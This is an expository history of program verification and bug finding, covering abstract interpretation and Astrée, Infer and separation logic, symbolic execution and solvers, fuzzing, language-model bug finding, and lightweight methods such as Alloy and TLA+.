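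## Static analysis by abstract interpretation

Software rarely has the fixed sizes and short operations that helped chip designers, so a tool usually cannot examine every state. Abstract interpretation instead replaces exact values with simpler descriptions, such as "between 0 and 999", and runs the program on those descriptions. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory in 1977, and static analysers based on it compute loop invariants automatically.

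Abstract interpretation came directly out of program proving. In 1973 Radhia Cousot attended a summer school where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants for them. As Cousot (2024) recalls in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, she had the idea of calculating the invariants instead, starting with intervals. In the mid-1970s, compiler writers were developing their own general framework for program analysis to make code run faster. The Cousots feared that others had "invented everything before us" when colleagues showed them earlier work of this kind, but none of it could handle intervals.

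### Calculating with intervals

The interval [a, b] stands for every number from a to b. An analyser adds two intervals by adding their lower ends and their upper ends. If binary search runs on an array of at most 1,000 elements, low and high both lie in [0, 999] while the search continues. Their sum lies in [0, 1998], so it cannot overflow. If the array can have up to 2,147,483,647 elements, the sum could reach 4,294,967,292, and the analyser correctly warns of an overflow.

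Where two paths through a program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that covers both. Suppose one branch sets x to −1 and the other sets it to 1. The result is [−1, 1], which includes 0, so a later division by x causes a false alarm. The method makes mistakes only in this direction. An interval may include values that never occur, but it never omits one that does, and this makes the analysis sound. (Researchers have since used intervals to bound the outputs of neural networks, as discussed later.)

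Loops are harder. In this example, the array `a` has 12 elements, at positions 0 to 11:

```
i = 1;
while (i <= 10)
    i = i + 1;
a[i] = 0;
```

The loop ends with `i` equal to 11, so the last line is safe. To prove this, the analyser needs an interval that contains `i` every time the program reaches the test. On the first arrival the interval is [1, 1]. One pass through the loop extends it to [1, 2], the next to [1, 3], and so on up to [1, 11]. Only values up to 10 enter the loop, and adding 1 gives at most 11, so the interval stops growing and the analyser has found a loop invariant.

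With a limit of a billion in place of 10, the same procedure would need a billion rounds, and with no limit it might never stop. The Cousots' solution was widening, which replaces any end of an interval that is still moving with infinity. A second operation, narrowing, then recovers some of the lost precision:

| Step | Interval for `i` at the test |
|---|---|
| First arrival | [1, 1] |
| After one pass | [1, 2] |
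| Widening, because the upper end rose | [1, ∞) |
| Another pass, as a check | [1, 11], which lies inside [1, ∞) |
| Narrowing | [1, 11] |

The check shows that [1, ∞) is an invariant, so the analyser could stop there. But it could then conclude only that `i` lies in [11, ∞) when the loop ends, and it would raise a false alarm about `a[i]`. Narrowing replaces the infinite upper bound with the finite one from the extra pass. This is safe because a pass that starts from every possible value, plus some impossible ones, still produces every possible value. Now `i` is exactly 11 when the loop ends, and the alarm disappears. According to Giacobazzi and Ranzato's *History of Abstract Interpretation* (2021), the Cousots analysed the same loop with widening alone in their first report, in 1975, and got [11, ∞).

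Narrowing cannot remove every false alarm. Suppose the loop also increases a second counter, `k`, which starts at 1, and the last line writes to `a[k]`. The write is still safe, because `k` always equals `i`. But no test limits `k`, so widening extends its interval to [1, ∞) and further passes leave it unchanged. Intervals describe each variable separately, so they cannot express that `k` equals `i`. Other kinds of description, called abstract domains, can express it, but they take more time and memory. Much of the work of building an analyser is choosing domains that are precise enough to avoid false alarms without taking too much time or memory.

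### Ariane 5 and Polyspace

Industry made little use of the theory for two decades. According to Giacobazzi and Ranzato, the first industrial application was an interval analysis in an Ada compiler that the French company Alsys developed between 1980 and 1987. Most compiler writers already had efficient methods, and researchers on functional languages relied on types.

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software in a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The software was converting a 64-bit number, which depended on horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The number was too large, so the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had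 failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

The software came from Ariane 4, which built up horizontal velocity more slowly. The calculation that failed was useful only before lift-off, but it kept running during the flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement that no longer applied.

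An interval analyser detects this kind of error by checking whether the number's interval fits inside [−32,768, 32,767]. But a warning might not have saved the rocket. The engineers had already identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Anyone who received the warning could have dismissed it for the same reasons, or removed it by giving the analyser Ariane 4's velocities.

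The accident did create demand for analysers. Alain Deutsch, a former doctoral student of Patrick Cousot, was on the team from the French research institute INRIA that studied the bug. He used IABC, his prototype analyser for Ada programs, which handled software of industrial size. INRIA, the French space agency and the manufacturer Aerospatiale then pushed for a company to develop IABC. Deutsch and Daniel Pilaud founded PolySpace Technologies in Grenoble in 1999, and MathWorks bought it in 2007.

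### Astrée and the Airbus A340

A compiler can tolerate false alarms because it can leave a run-time check in place wherever the analysis fails, but in a proof somebody has to resolve every alarm. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented June 2003) estimated that false alarms on 5 per cent of operations in a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to clear by hand. General-purpose analysers typically had rates of 10 to 20 per cent, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. *ASTRÉE*, a set of slides by Mauborgne, one of the developers, says that industrial users could not hire highly educated experts or investigate too many false alarms.

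Patrick Cousot proposed specialising an analyser for one family of programs. In November 2001 his group in Paris began building Astrée for flight-control software. Such a program repeatedly reads its sensors, computes, sends out its results and waits for the next clock tick. A tool generates most of the code from control engineers' diagrams, so the same patterns recur throughout. The programs never request memory while running, their functions never call themselves, and they use pointers only to pass variables to functions. These restrictions, which Airbus had adopted for other reasons, spared Astrée's developers the features of C that are hardest to analyse.

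The developers began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm about it was false. An early version of the analyser raised 1,200. The team traced alarms back to their causes and, where the existing domains could not express the invariant they needed, designed new ones:

- **Clocks.** Some counters go up at most once per clock tick. Since a flight has a maximum length, they cannot overflow.
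- **Octagons.** These record limits on the sum or difference of two variables, which would settle the example with `i` and `k`. The cost grows with the cube of the number of variables, so Astrée applies them to small groups, of about four variables on average.
- **Decision trees.** These link true/false variables to numbers. A program may record whether x is zero and, much later, consult that record before dividing by x.
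- **Ellipsoids.** These deal with digital filters, which smooth a signal by computing each output from the previous two.

The ellipsoids show how much knowledge of control engineering went into the tool. A typical filter computes its next output as 1.5X − 0.7Y + t, where X is the latest output, Y is the one before and t is the new input. If X and Y can each lie anywhere between −M and M, interval arithmetic allows the next output to reach 2.2M plus the input. The interval more than doubles at each step, and widening extends it to infinity.

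In reality the outputs stay small. Without new input, each step multiplies X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y² by 0.7. If the input always lies between −1 and 1 and the filter starts from zero, this quantity never exceeds about 37.5, which keeps every output between about −14 and 14. On a graph of X against Y, the possible values lie within a tilted ellipse, which no pair of intervals can describe. Astrée uses the same reasoning but allows for rounding errors.

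By June 2003 the new domains and other refinements had cut the 1,200 alarms to 11, or to three on some versions of the program. The invariant for the program's main loop contained about 82,000 assertions, roughly a hundred times as many as the invariant Intel's engineers wrote by hand for the Core i7. In November 2003 Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes and raised no alarms. This proved that the software had no run-time errors such as overflows, divisions by zero and out-of-range array accesses.

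The developers had tuned Astrée on this family of programs, so the result alone is weak evidence of how well other people could use it. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* provides better evidence from two Airbus engineers, Souyris and Delmas, who analysed a program of about 200,000 lines. Their first run produced 467 alarms, and adjusting the tool's options left 327. Many of these came from a function that divided by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. In the table they examined, neighbours always differed by more than 1, but Astrée had grouped all positions together, so it could not rule out a difference of zero. The engineers set it to consider each position separately, which cut the total to 11.

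One of those 11 was technically a real error. The program put the value 3,090,427,953 into a 32-bit integer variable too small to hold it. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard does not guarantee the result. After further work, no false alarms remained. Souyris and Delmas reported that a non-expert engineer could do this work, but only after learning the principles behind the tool.

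They also pointed out that a program free of run-time errors is not necessarily safe. Astrée gives partial guarantees, like those in the "no overflow" and "index in range" rows for binary search. A program could pass and still steer the aircraft the wrong way. The proof also depends on the engineers' assumptions about the program's surroundings, such as the range of each sensor and the maximum length of a flight. The Ariane engineers got an assumption of this kind wrong.

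Airbus applied Astrée to the A380's flight-control software at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight. In 2008 the tool proved the absence of run-time errors in a C version of the docking software for a European cargo spacecraft, according to AbsInt, the German company that has sold Astrée since December 2009. AbsInt later extended Astrée to C++ and to programs that request memory as they run. Asynchronous software, in which several tasks can interrupt one another, was much harder to analyze, according to the French research funder ANR.

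### A place in aircraft certification

When Airbus adopted Astrée, the aviation industry's software standard was DO-178B, which relied mainly on reviews and tests. Its successor, DO-178C, appeared in 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which covers abstract interpretation, model checking and deductive proof. Formal methods are optional under the new standard, but a manufacturer can now count a sound analysis towards some objectives that it would otherwise meet through reviews or tests. It has to justify the claim that the method is sound, show that the tool is trustworthy, and still test the software on the real hardware.

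### Infer and separation logic

Facebook could not restrict its programmers to a small part of C. Its phone apps constantly allocate memory and use pointers everywhere, and thousands of engineers change the code every day. Its analyser, Infer, also uses abstract interpretation, but it describes memory with separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic that John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000.

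Pointers had troubled Hoare's method because two of them may refer to the same place. Suppose `x` and `y` each point to a memory cell containing 3, and the program writes 4 through `x`. If they point to the same cell, `y` now leads to 4 as well. A proof in ordinary logic has to consider this possibility for every pair of pointers. Separation logic adds a symbol, `*`, that means "and, in a separate part of memory":

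```
before:  x ↦ 3  *  y ↦ 3
after:   x ↦ 4  *  y ↦ 3
```

Because the cells are separate, the write cannot affect `y`. In general, a proof about a procedure only has to mention the memory the procedure uses. All other memory stays unchanged, however large the program is.

Someone still has to say what memory each procedure needs. In 2009 O'Hearn and three colleagues published bi-abduction, which works this out automatically. At each call, the analyser compares what it has established so far with what the called procedure requires, and solves for two unknowns:

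```
established * missing   implies   required * left over
```

Suppose the analyser has established that `x` and `z` point to valid, separate cells, and the program calls a procedure that copies a value from `x` to `y`. The procedure requires valid cells at `x` and `y`. The missing part is a valid cell at `y`, and the part left over is the cell at `z`. The analyser adds the missing part to the calling procedure's precondition and continues. It can therefore summarise each procedure without seeing the whole program. When a programmer changes a few procedures, the analyser has to redo only those and the ones that depend on them. Bi-abduction removes much of the work of writing specifications and makes the analysis fast enough to repeat for every change.

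Several of these researchers had founded Monoidics, which Facebook bought in 2013. Like Astrée's developers, they wrote their analyser in OCaml, a descendant of ML.

### Why Infer gave up strict soundness

The published form of bi-abduction was sound for a simplified language. On Facebook's apps, a sound analyser would have had to raise an alarm wherever it failed to complete a proof, which would have happened constantly, for example at calls to libraries whose code was unavailable. Infer's developers instead had it make optimistic assumptions about unfamiliar code, explore a limited number of possibilities, and report only the failures that looked most like real bugs. As a result, Infer misses some errors, and it still raises some false alarms. O'Hearn later proposed an "incorrectness logic" as a theory for bug finding. A proof in this logic shows that a particular error can happen, whereas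 Hoare's logic covers everything a program might do.

Accuracy was not enough to make programmers act on the reports. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team first ran Infer overnight on the whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the bugs it reported to developers. The team thought that fewer than a fifth of the reports were false alarms, yet developers fixed almost none of the assigned bugs. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, when colleagues check new code before it is merged. Developers fixed about 70 per cent of the problems it reported at that stage.

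Distefano and colleagues give two reasons why the fix rate rose. A programmer in the middle of a change already has the code in mind, whereas returning to old code takes effort. During code review, the report also goes to the person who wrote the code, so nobody has to work out who should fix it. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, since the overnight reports included old code that may have run for years without trouble. A fix also does not prove that the bug was real, because a programmer may change harmless code to get rid of a comment. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 70 per cent is too large to dismiss, and it came from changing when programmers saw the reports.

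The two tools suit different users. When Astrée raises no alarms, Airbus has a proof that its program contains no run-time errors, provided the assumptions about sensors and flight times are correct. That proof depended on unusually restricted code and on specialists who designed abstract domains for it. Infer can miss many errors, but Facebook can run it on millions of lines of code that nobody wrote with analysis in mind. This made Infer a competitor of bug finders such as Coverity, which never aimed at proof.

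## Provers and solvers turned into bug finders

Infer's developers gave up strict soundness so that programmers would get reports worth acting on. Researchers who built theorem provers had made a similar trade in the 1990s. To prove that a program never reads outside an array, a verifier typically gives its solver the opposite claim, that some input makes the program do so. If the claim has no solution, the program is safe. If it has one, the proof fails, but the solution gives testers what they look for, an input that may trigger the error.

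### Solving for the failing input

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of numbers, much as Intel's symbolic simulation puts variables on a chip's input wires. At each branch the tool follows both directions and records what must be true of the input on each. The requirements that build up along one route through the program form its path condition. *KLEE* (Cadar, 2009), a set of slides, uses a faulty function for computing absolute values. A version of it looks like this:

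```
int bad_abs(int x) {
    if (x < 0)     return -x;
    if (x == 1234) return -x;
    return x;
}
```

The result should never be negative. For each path, the tool adds "the result is negative" to the path condition and passes the combined formula to a solver:

| Path condition | Result | Input that makes the result negative |
|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | −x | −2,147,483,648 |
| x ≥ 0 and x = 1234 | −x | 1234 |
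| x ≥ 0 and x ≠ 1234 | x | None |

The first path has an overflow bug, as in the binary search, because on most machines negating −2,147,483,648 gives the same number back. The second path contains the obvious mistake. The third formula has no solution, which proves the third path correct for every input that takes it. Random 32-bit tests would hit a failing input about once in two billion attempts.

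The drawback of symbolic execution is the number of paths it has to explore. Thirty independent branches in a row give more than a billion paths, and a loop can add more with every pass. On real programs, symbolic execution usually runs out of time before it has explored them all, so it can find bugs but cannot prove that there are no others.

### From verifiers to fast solvers

James King, who had built an early program verifier as Floyd's doctoral student, published a paper on symbolic execution in 1976. He presented the technique as a practical approach between testing and proof. Robert Boyer and two colleagues at SRI had described a similar system a year earlier. Neither King nor Boyer's group had a solver that could handle the formulas large programs produce.

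In 1979, at Stanford, Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published a way to build a solver by combining separate procedures for arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data. They used it in a verifier for Pascal programs. Suppose a formula requires i ≤ j, j ≤ i and a[i] ≠ a[j]. The arithmetic procedure can't handle arrays, but it can derive i = j from the first two requirements. It passes this equation to the array procedure, which derives a[i] = a[j]. That contradicts the third requirement, so the formula has no solution.

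Nelson later worked at Digital's research laboratory in Palo Alto, where he and his colleagues built extended static checkers, first for Modula-3 and then for Java. Programmers annotated each procedure with what it required and guaranteed, and a prover looked for ways it could go wrong. The team deliberately gave up soundness. Its Java checker normally considered only the first pass or so through a loop, so programmers didn't have to write invariants, but the checker missed errors that appear in later passes. It also ignored arithmetic overflow, so it could not have caught the faulty midpoint. Users still complained about the work of annotating and false alarms.

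SAT solvers improved enormously around 2000. A SAT solver guesses the value of a variable, follows the consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. GRASP, from the University of Michigan in 1996, also identified which guesses had caused the contradiction. If the cause was setting *a* to true and *b* to false, it added the rule "not *a*, or *b*" and never tried that combination again. Chaff, from Princeton in 2001, made the search much faster. Both came from researchers in chip-design automation, so much of what made later bug finders practical did not come from attempts to prove programs correct.

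Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere, Edmund Clarke and two colleagues introduced in 1999, put these solvers to work on errors within k steps. For a system with states s0, s1 and so on, it builds this formula:

```
Start(s0) and Step(s0, s1) and ... and Step(s(k-1), sk)
          and (Bad(s0) or Bad(s1) or ... or Bad(sk))
```

Any solution the solver finds is a run of the system that reaches a bad state. CBMC, a tool that Clarke's group published in 2004, applies this method to C programs by replacing each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. It can also check whether any run could need more copies. If no run could, the search covers every run. For example, binary search needs at most 31 passes through its loop on the largest array that 32-bit positions allow, so 31 copies are enough.

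Microsoft's Z3, which Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner presented in 2008, combined the new SAT techniques with descendants of Nelson and Oppen's method. The SAT part chooses which conditions in a formula to make true, and the other procedures check whether numbers and arrays can satisfy them together. With Z3, engineers could use a powerful solver without building one. *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (Fitzgerald, 2020) uses it to write small programs. The solver proposes a candidate program, then searches for an input on which the candidate is wrong, and each such input constrains the next proposal. On some harder problems Fitzgerald gave up waiting for an answer, and this unpredictability also affects bug finders.

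### KLEE and SAGE

Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) tried their symbolic execution tool, KLEE, on software that was already heavily tested. They ran it on all 89 stand-alone programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic Unix utilities such as `ls` and `sort`. In about 89 hours, KLEE generated tests that covered 84.5 per cent of the utilities' lines, 16.8 percentage points more than the tests the developers had built up over fifteen years. It also found ten fatal errors in the utilities, three of them more than fifteen years old. Across 452 programs from several collections, it found 56 serious bugs.

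The bug counts are better evidence than the coverage, because a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. For example, testing `bad_abs` with −5 covers its first line but misses the overflow.

One of the bugs was in a version of `tr`, a utility that replaces characters. When an argument began with a square bracket, the program advanced two characters without checking for the end of the text. KLEE produced the command `tr [ "" ""`, which makes the program read past the end. Because KLEE's output is an ordinary test, an engineer can run it on the unmodified program and see the failure. False alarms were therefore rare, though bugs in KLEE itself caused some.

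Detecting wrong answers, unlike detecting crashes, requires a specification. Cadar and colleagues got round this by comparing Coreutils with BusyBox, a separate implementation of the same utilities for small devices. They used KLEE to search for inputs on which the two gave different results, and found functional errors as well as many harmless inconsistencies.

Solving formulas took most of KLEE's time, and the number of unfinished paths per program peaked at about 51,000 on average. Microsoft's SAGE reduced the problem by starting from a real file. It records one run of a program on that file, collects the conditions the run satisfied, then reverses them one at a time and solves for new files that send the program down a different path. In *Whitebox Fuzzing*, Molnar gives the example of a program that fails if x + 3 equals 13. If the first run uses x = 5, the recorded condition is x + 3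 ≠ 13. Reversing it gives x + 3 = 13, and the solver returns 10, a value that a random guess would have one chance in 2^32 of finding.

A good starting file takes SAGE deep into a program immediately. SAGE works on machine instructions, so it does not need the source code. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, the first paper on SAGE, reported that the tool detected a serious flaw in how Windows handled animated cursors, which extensive random testing and static analysis had missed. Microsoft was soon running SAGE every day on about 200 machines. During the development of Windows 7, SAGE found roughly a third of all the bugs uncovered by file fuzzing, which tests programs on deliberately altered files.

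Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so its other tools had already missed those bugs. That makes SAGE's share more impressive, although nobody reported what another tool would have found with the same machines. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar present the result in *SAGE* as proof that "program verification research" had reached more than a billion people without their knowledge. The claim is fair for the method, which goes back to King, but Microsoft began using it daily some three decades after King's paper, partly because solvers had to improve first.

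### A logic for incorrectness

Hoare's logic does not suit tools that report only some of what a program might do. Bug finding had long been part of industrial static analysis before anyone developed a sound theory for it, according to a workshop announcement from POPL (2024), a programming-languages conference. O'Hearn supplied one in 2019 with incorrectness logic. Edsko de Vries and Vasileios Koutavas had published a closely related logic in 2011 for a different purpose. In *Program analysis*, Bruni and Gori (2024) repeat O'Hearn's motivation that programmers may want correctness but spend most of their time reasoning about what goes wrong.

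The two logics differ in what they require of a final condition:

- In Hoare's logic, every run that starts in P and finishes must end in a state that satisfies the final condition.
- In incorrectness logic, every state that satisfies the final condition must be one that some run starting in P can reach.

When x can be any value, the final condition "the result is −1234" is valid for `bad_abs` in incorrectness logic, because x = 1234 produces it. "The result is negative" is not valid, because no input produces −5, for example. In Hoare's logic neither condition is valid, since most inputs give other results.

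A Hoare proof must account for every path through a program, whereas a tool using incorrectness logic may drop any path it has no time for, and the bugs it reports can still really happen. KLEE and SAGE had already worked roughly this way for a decade before the theory appeared, so it doesn't explain their success. But it gave later tools, including a newer analysis in Infer, a principled account of what they could safely ignore.

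### Random inputs are hard to beat

In its simplest form, fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs to find ones that crash it. This form uses no logic, and the technique began separately from formal methods. Modern fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches and keep altering the inputs that reach something new.

Fuzzing works well because a fuzzer may try thousands of inputs in the time a solver spends on one difficult formula. It does poorly on conditions that only a very particular value satisfies, such as 1234 in `bad_abs`. Developers have therefore combined the two approaches. Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest for automated hacking systems run by the US defence agency DARPA, used fuzzing to explore programs quickly and symbolic execution to get past narrow conditions.

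Language models have since become the stronger competitor. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, including in projects that fuzzers had been testing for years. One was in CGIF, a GIF library that assumed compressed data is never larger than the original. The compression method keeps a table of limited size and inserts an extra marker when the table fills up. Claude used this to build an input whose compressed output was too large for the space reserved for it. Tests that ran every line and every branch of CGIF could still have missed the flaw, because triggering it takes a specific sequence of operations.

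Maintainers can check such reports as they can KLEE's, by running them. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner about radare2, a program for examining compiled code. Every report included steps to reproduce the failure, and pancake tested them all and spotted no false alarms. The project had already used static analysis and fuzzing for years.

Fuzzers still find bugs that language models miss. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google regularly runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25 per cent. Further experiments put the overlap nearer 60 per cent, which still leaves many flaws that only one tool could find.

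### Attempted proofs without a solver

Logic bugs are harder to recognise than crashes because the program keeps running but does the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) tested four ways of using language models to find them: code review, informal proof, symbolic execution and fuzzing. The first two were the simplest and worked best. In code review, the model reads the source and looks for flaws. In informal proof, it tries to prove that the code is correct, and a step it cannot justify points to a possible bug.

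Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, gives the results for 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in SQLite and three other projects, with three attempts per bug:

| Method | Bugs found when told which rule the code broke |
|---|---|
| Informal proof | 21 |
| Code review | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 |
| Fuzzing with checks written by the model | 1 |

Without the hint, code review found 11 and informal proof found 8. The model therefore had more trouble working out what the code should do than finding where it failed.

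The ranking is tentative because the sample is small and newer models have memorised some of the old bugs, which probably helps a model that reads code more than it helps a solver. Fuzzing may also look worse than it is, because developers of heavily fuzzed projects have already fixed the bugs that fuzzers find easily. But memorisation cannot explain the discovery of new bugs. Claude used informal proofs to find more than 100 soundness errors in Linux's eBPF verifier, a static analyser that decides whether a user's small program may safely run inside the operating-system kernel. One error, present since 2020, let a local user gain extra privileges. Claude also found several dozen flaws in Rust's type checking. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that reads freed memory despite containing no `unsafe` code.

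The winning methods still use failed proofs to find bugs, but they need no solver and no formal logic. Formal proof can also find bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a report from Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of proposed bug fixes, including some for bugs that depended on timing.

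Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, accept that the bugs are real but warn against reading the proofs as evidence that the rest of the code is correct. The model had written its own description of the program, and such descriptions can be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the textbook algorithm and missed how Etcd differed. An inaccurate description does less harm in bug finding, because an engineer can check each suspected bug against the real code. If the model finds no bug, there is nothing to check, and a mistake in the description may go unnoticed.

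### Where solvers still have an edge

Solvers no longer have a clear lead in finding bugs in ordinary source code. In Anthropic's test, symbolic execution did worse than both simpler methods even when the rule to check was known. Solvers remain good at awkward arithmetic, and an AI agent can call one when it needs an exact input. Their more lasting advantage is that they can prove no failing input exists within the model and bounds the engineer has set, whereas a language model that reads the code and reports nothing may have missed a bug.

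Compiler engineers rely on this when they use Alive2, a tool built on Z3. The tool compares a function before and after optimisation and tries either to prove the change correct or to find an input that exposes a difference. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, report that more than 600 entries in the bug tracker of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, link to Alive2's online version. They also worried that Alive2 might approve a bad optimisation, so they tested it with a random program generator. They generated pairs of similar functions and kept those whose results differed when run, all of which Alive2 should reject.

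## Partial specification and lightweight formal methods

Nelson's static checkers and Infer grew out of more ambitious verification work. In 1996 Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University argued that researchers should aim for less from the start.

### The case for doing less

Jackson and Wing, in *Lightweight formal methods*, began with cost. Decades of experience with interactive provers suggested that a proof usually cost about ten times as much as the specification, and many projects could not afford even the specification. Outside safety-critical work, they thought, engineers should use formal methods to catch serious design errors while these are still cheap to fix. They proposed leaving four things partial:

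- **Language.** Researchers had judged specification languages mainly by how much they could express. Jackson and Wing wanted languages limited enough for a tool to analyse automatically.
- **Modelling.** Nobody can formalise every property of a large system. Engineers should first decide which risks a specification is meant to reduce, and know where it will fall short.
- **Analysis.** Most specifications contain errors, so a tool should find errors reliably even if it cannot prove a correct specification correct.
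- **Composition.** A large system needs several partial specifications, which have to fit together. Jackson and Wing admitted that nobody understood well how to combine them.

A common objection was that partial analysis is no better than testing, because a clean report does not mean there are no errors. Jackson and Wing replied that the main problem with testing is that it misses bugs. A model checker that works through an enormous number of states misses far fewer. This is a good answer for an engineer who would otherwise only test, but it does not help someone who needs to know that a system is safe.

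Dill and Rushby drew similar advice from chip design in *Acceptance of Formal Methods* (1996), published in the same issue of the magazine *Computer*. Cache-coherence protocols keep processors' local copies of the same data consistent. A tool can check all the states of a scaled-down model with four processors, one unit of cache and two data values, even though there are millions of them. Simulation of the full system covers only a small part of it. Both approaches miss some bugs, but the scaled-down checks had found errors in the protocols of two published standards.

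By 2007 this view had become common. In *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream*, Rushby recalled that engineers had seen formal methods as something to use only if a professor or regulator insisted. He attributed the change to better automation, design tools that produce analysable models early in a project, and the discovery that results short of full functional correctness are valuable. One of his examples was the bug finder Coverity, which had found about 7,600 bugs in 17.5 million lines of open-source C. Coverity's developers had never aimed at proof, however, and Rushby does not separate the effect of lower aims from that of faster solvers.

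### Alloy and small counterexamples

Jackson later built the kind of language he and Wing had called for. His first tool, Nitpick, handled part of Z, a specification notation based on set theory. *The Alloyed Joys of Software Engineering Research* (Jackson, 2017) dates Nitpick to 1995 and its successor, Alloy, to 1999. An Alloy model consists of sets of objects, relations between them, and constraints. *A Micromodularity Mechanism* (2001) says that lightweight use requires "an unusually small and simple language".

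Even Alloy is too expressive for a complete automatic analysis, so the user sets a scope, such as five objects of each type, and the tool looks for a counterexample within it. At that scope, a binary relation has 25 possible links and so still has 2^25, or about 34 million, possible values. Five such relations have about 4 × 10^37 possible combinations of values. Alloy turns each possible link into a true/false variable and passes the problem to a SAT solver, which usually has to examine only a tiny fraction of the cases. The 2001 version of Alloy already used the SAT solver Chaff.

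Alloy relies on the small-scope hypothesis, which says that most bugs show up in some small example. In many case studies, researchers have found that a small scope would have exposed every bug they discovered. But these studies would have missed any bug that appears only in scopes too large to search.

The binary search bug is consistent with the hypothesis, even though triggering it in practice takes an array of roughly a billion elements. A small model makes the bug easy to find, as long as the model includes overflow. With 4-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7, a search of six elements can reach low = 3 and high = 5, and their sum wraps round to −8.

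### No published version of Chord was correct

Chord, a protocol published in 2001, lets computers find each other's data without a central server. Each member has a number and points to its successor, the member with the next higher number. The member with the highest number points back to the one with the lowest, forming a ring. Members may join or crash at any time, and once the changes stop, the protocol should eventually repair the ring. The original paper advertised "provable correctness", and for several years it was the fourth-most-cited paper in computer science.

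Pamela Zave of AT&T modelled Chord in about 100 lines of Alloy. *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012) reported that no published version of Chord was correct. Chord's designers had listed properties that should always hold. Zave formalised these as seven invariants, and none of them held for the 2001 version.

One failure begins with a ring of only two members, 25 and 60. Each member stores a successor and a backup, which is the next member after the successor. Member 25 therefore has 60 as its successor and itself as its backup.

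1. Members 31 and 19 join. The successor of 25 is now 31, and the successor of 60 is now 19, but 25 and 60 have not yet updated their backups.
2. Members 31 and 19 crash.
3. Member 25 switches to its backup, which is itself, and 60 does the same.

Each is now a ring of one, and the protocol can never reconnect them.

Zave found such failures by working backwards by hand from a broken state, then used Alloy to check the result. Alloy did not find them by itself because a typical failure took about 20 events, and the tool could search only sequences of fewer than five.

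David Wetherall, whose public review accompanied the paper, thought it unclear whether the flaws mattered in practice, because working systems may have other ways to repair a broken ring. Other critics said that implementers had already fixed the flaws, or that the flaws were extremely unlikely to cause trouble. Zave (2016), in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, answered that some implementations still had them and that users had reported Chord systems to be unreliable. Neither side measured how often a ring had broken for these reasons.

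The 2016 paper also gave a corrected version of Chord, as efficient as the original, with two proofs. An informal proof covers networks of any size, and an automated Alloy proof covers small ones. Zave had used Alloy to learn which theorems were likely to be true before looking for the general proof. The informal proof later needed a correction, which Zave supplies in *How to Make Chord Correct*. Developers at Amazon have said that the discovery of Chord's flaws persuaded them to try formal methods.

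### TLA+, a language for designs

Leslie Lamport's view of languages was nearly the opposite of Jackson and Wing's. Batson and Lamport (2003) say in *High-Level Specifications* that TLA+ was not designed to make tools easy, "or even possible", to build. Lamport wanted to write down the kind of reasoning that Floyd and Hoare had begun, but for systems in which many processes run at once, and he found that ordinary logic and set theory, with a few additions, were enough.

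A TLA+ specification describes the possible starting states and the possible steps. This one describes the printer lock from the discussion of model checking:

```
Init == state = [p \in {1, 2} |-> "idle"]

Ask(p)     == /\ state[p] = "idle"
              /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![p] = "waiting"]
Take(p)    == /\ state[p] = "waiting"
              /\ \A q \in {1, 2} : state[q] # "using"
              /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![p] = "using"]
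Release(p) == /\ state[p] = "using"
              /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![p] = "idle"]

Next == \E p \in {1, 2} : Ask(p) \/ Take(p) \/ Release(p)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_state
```

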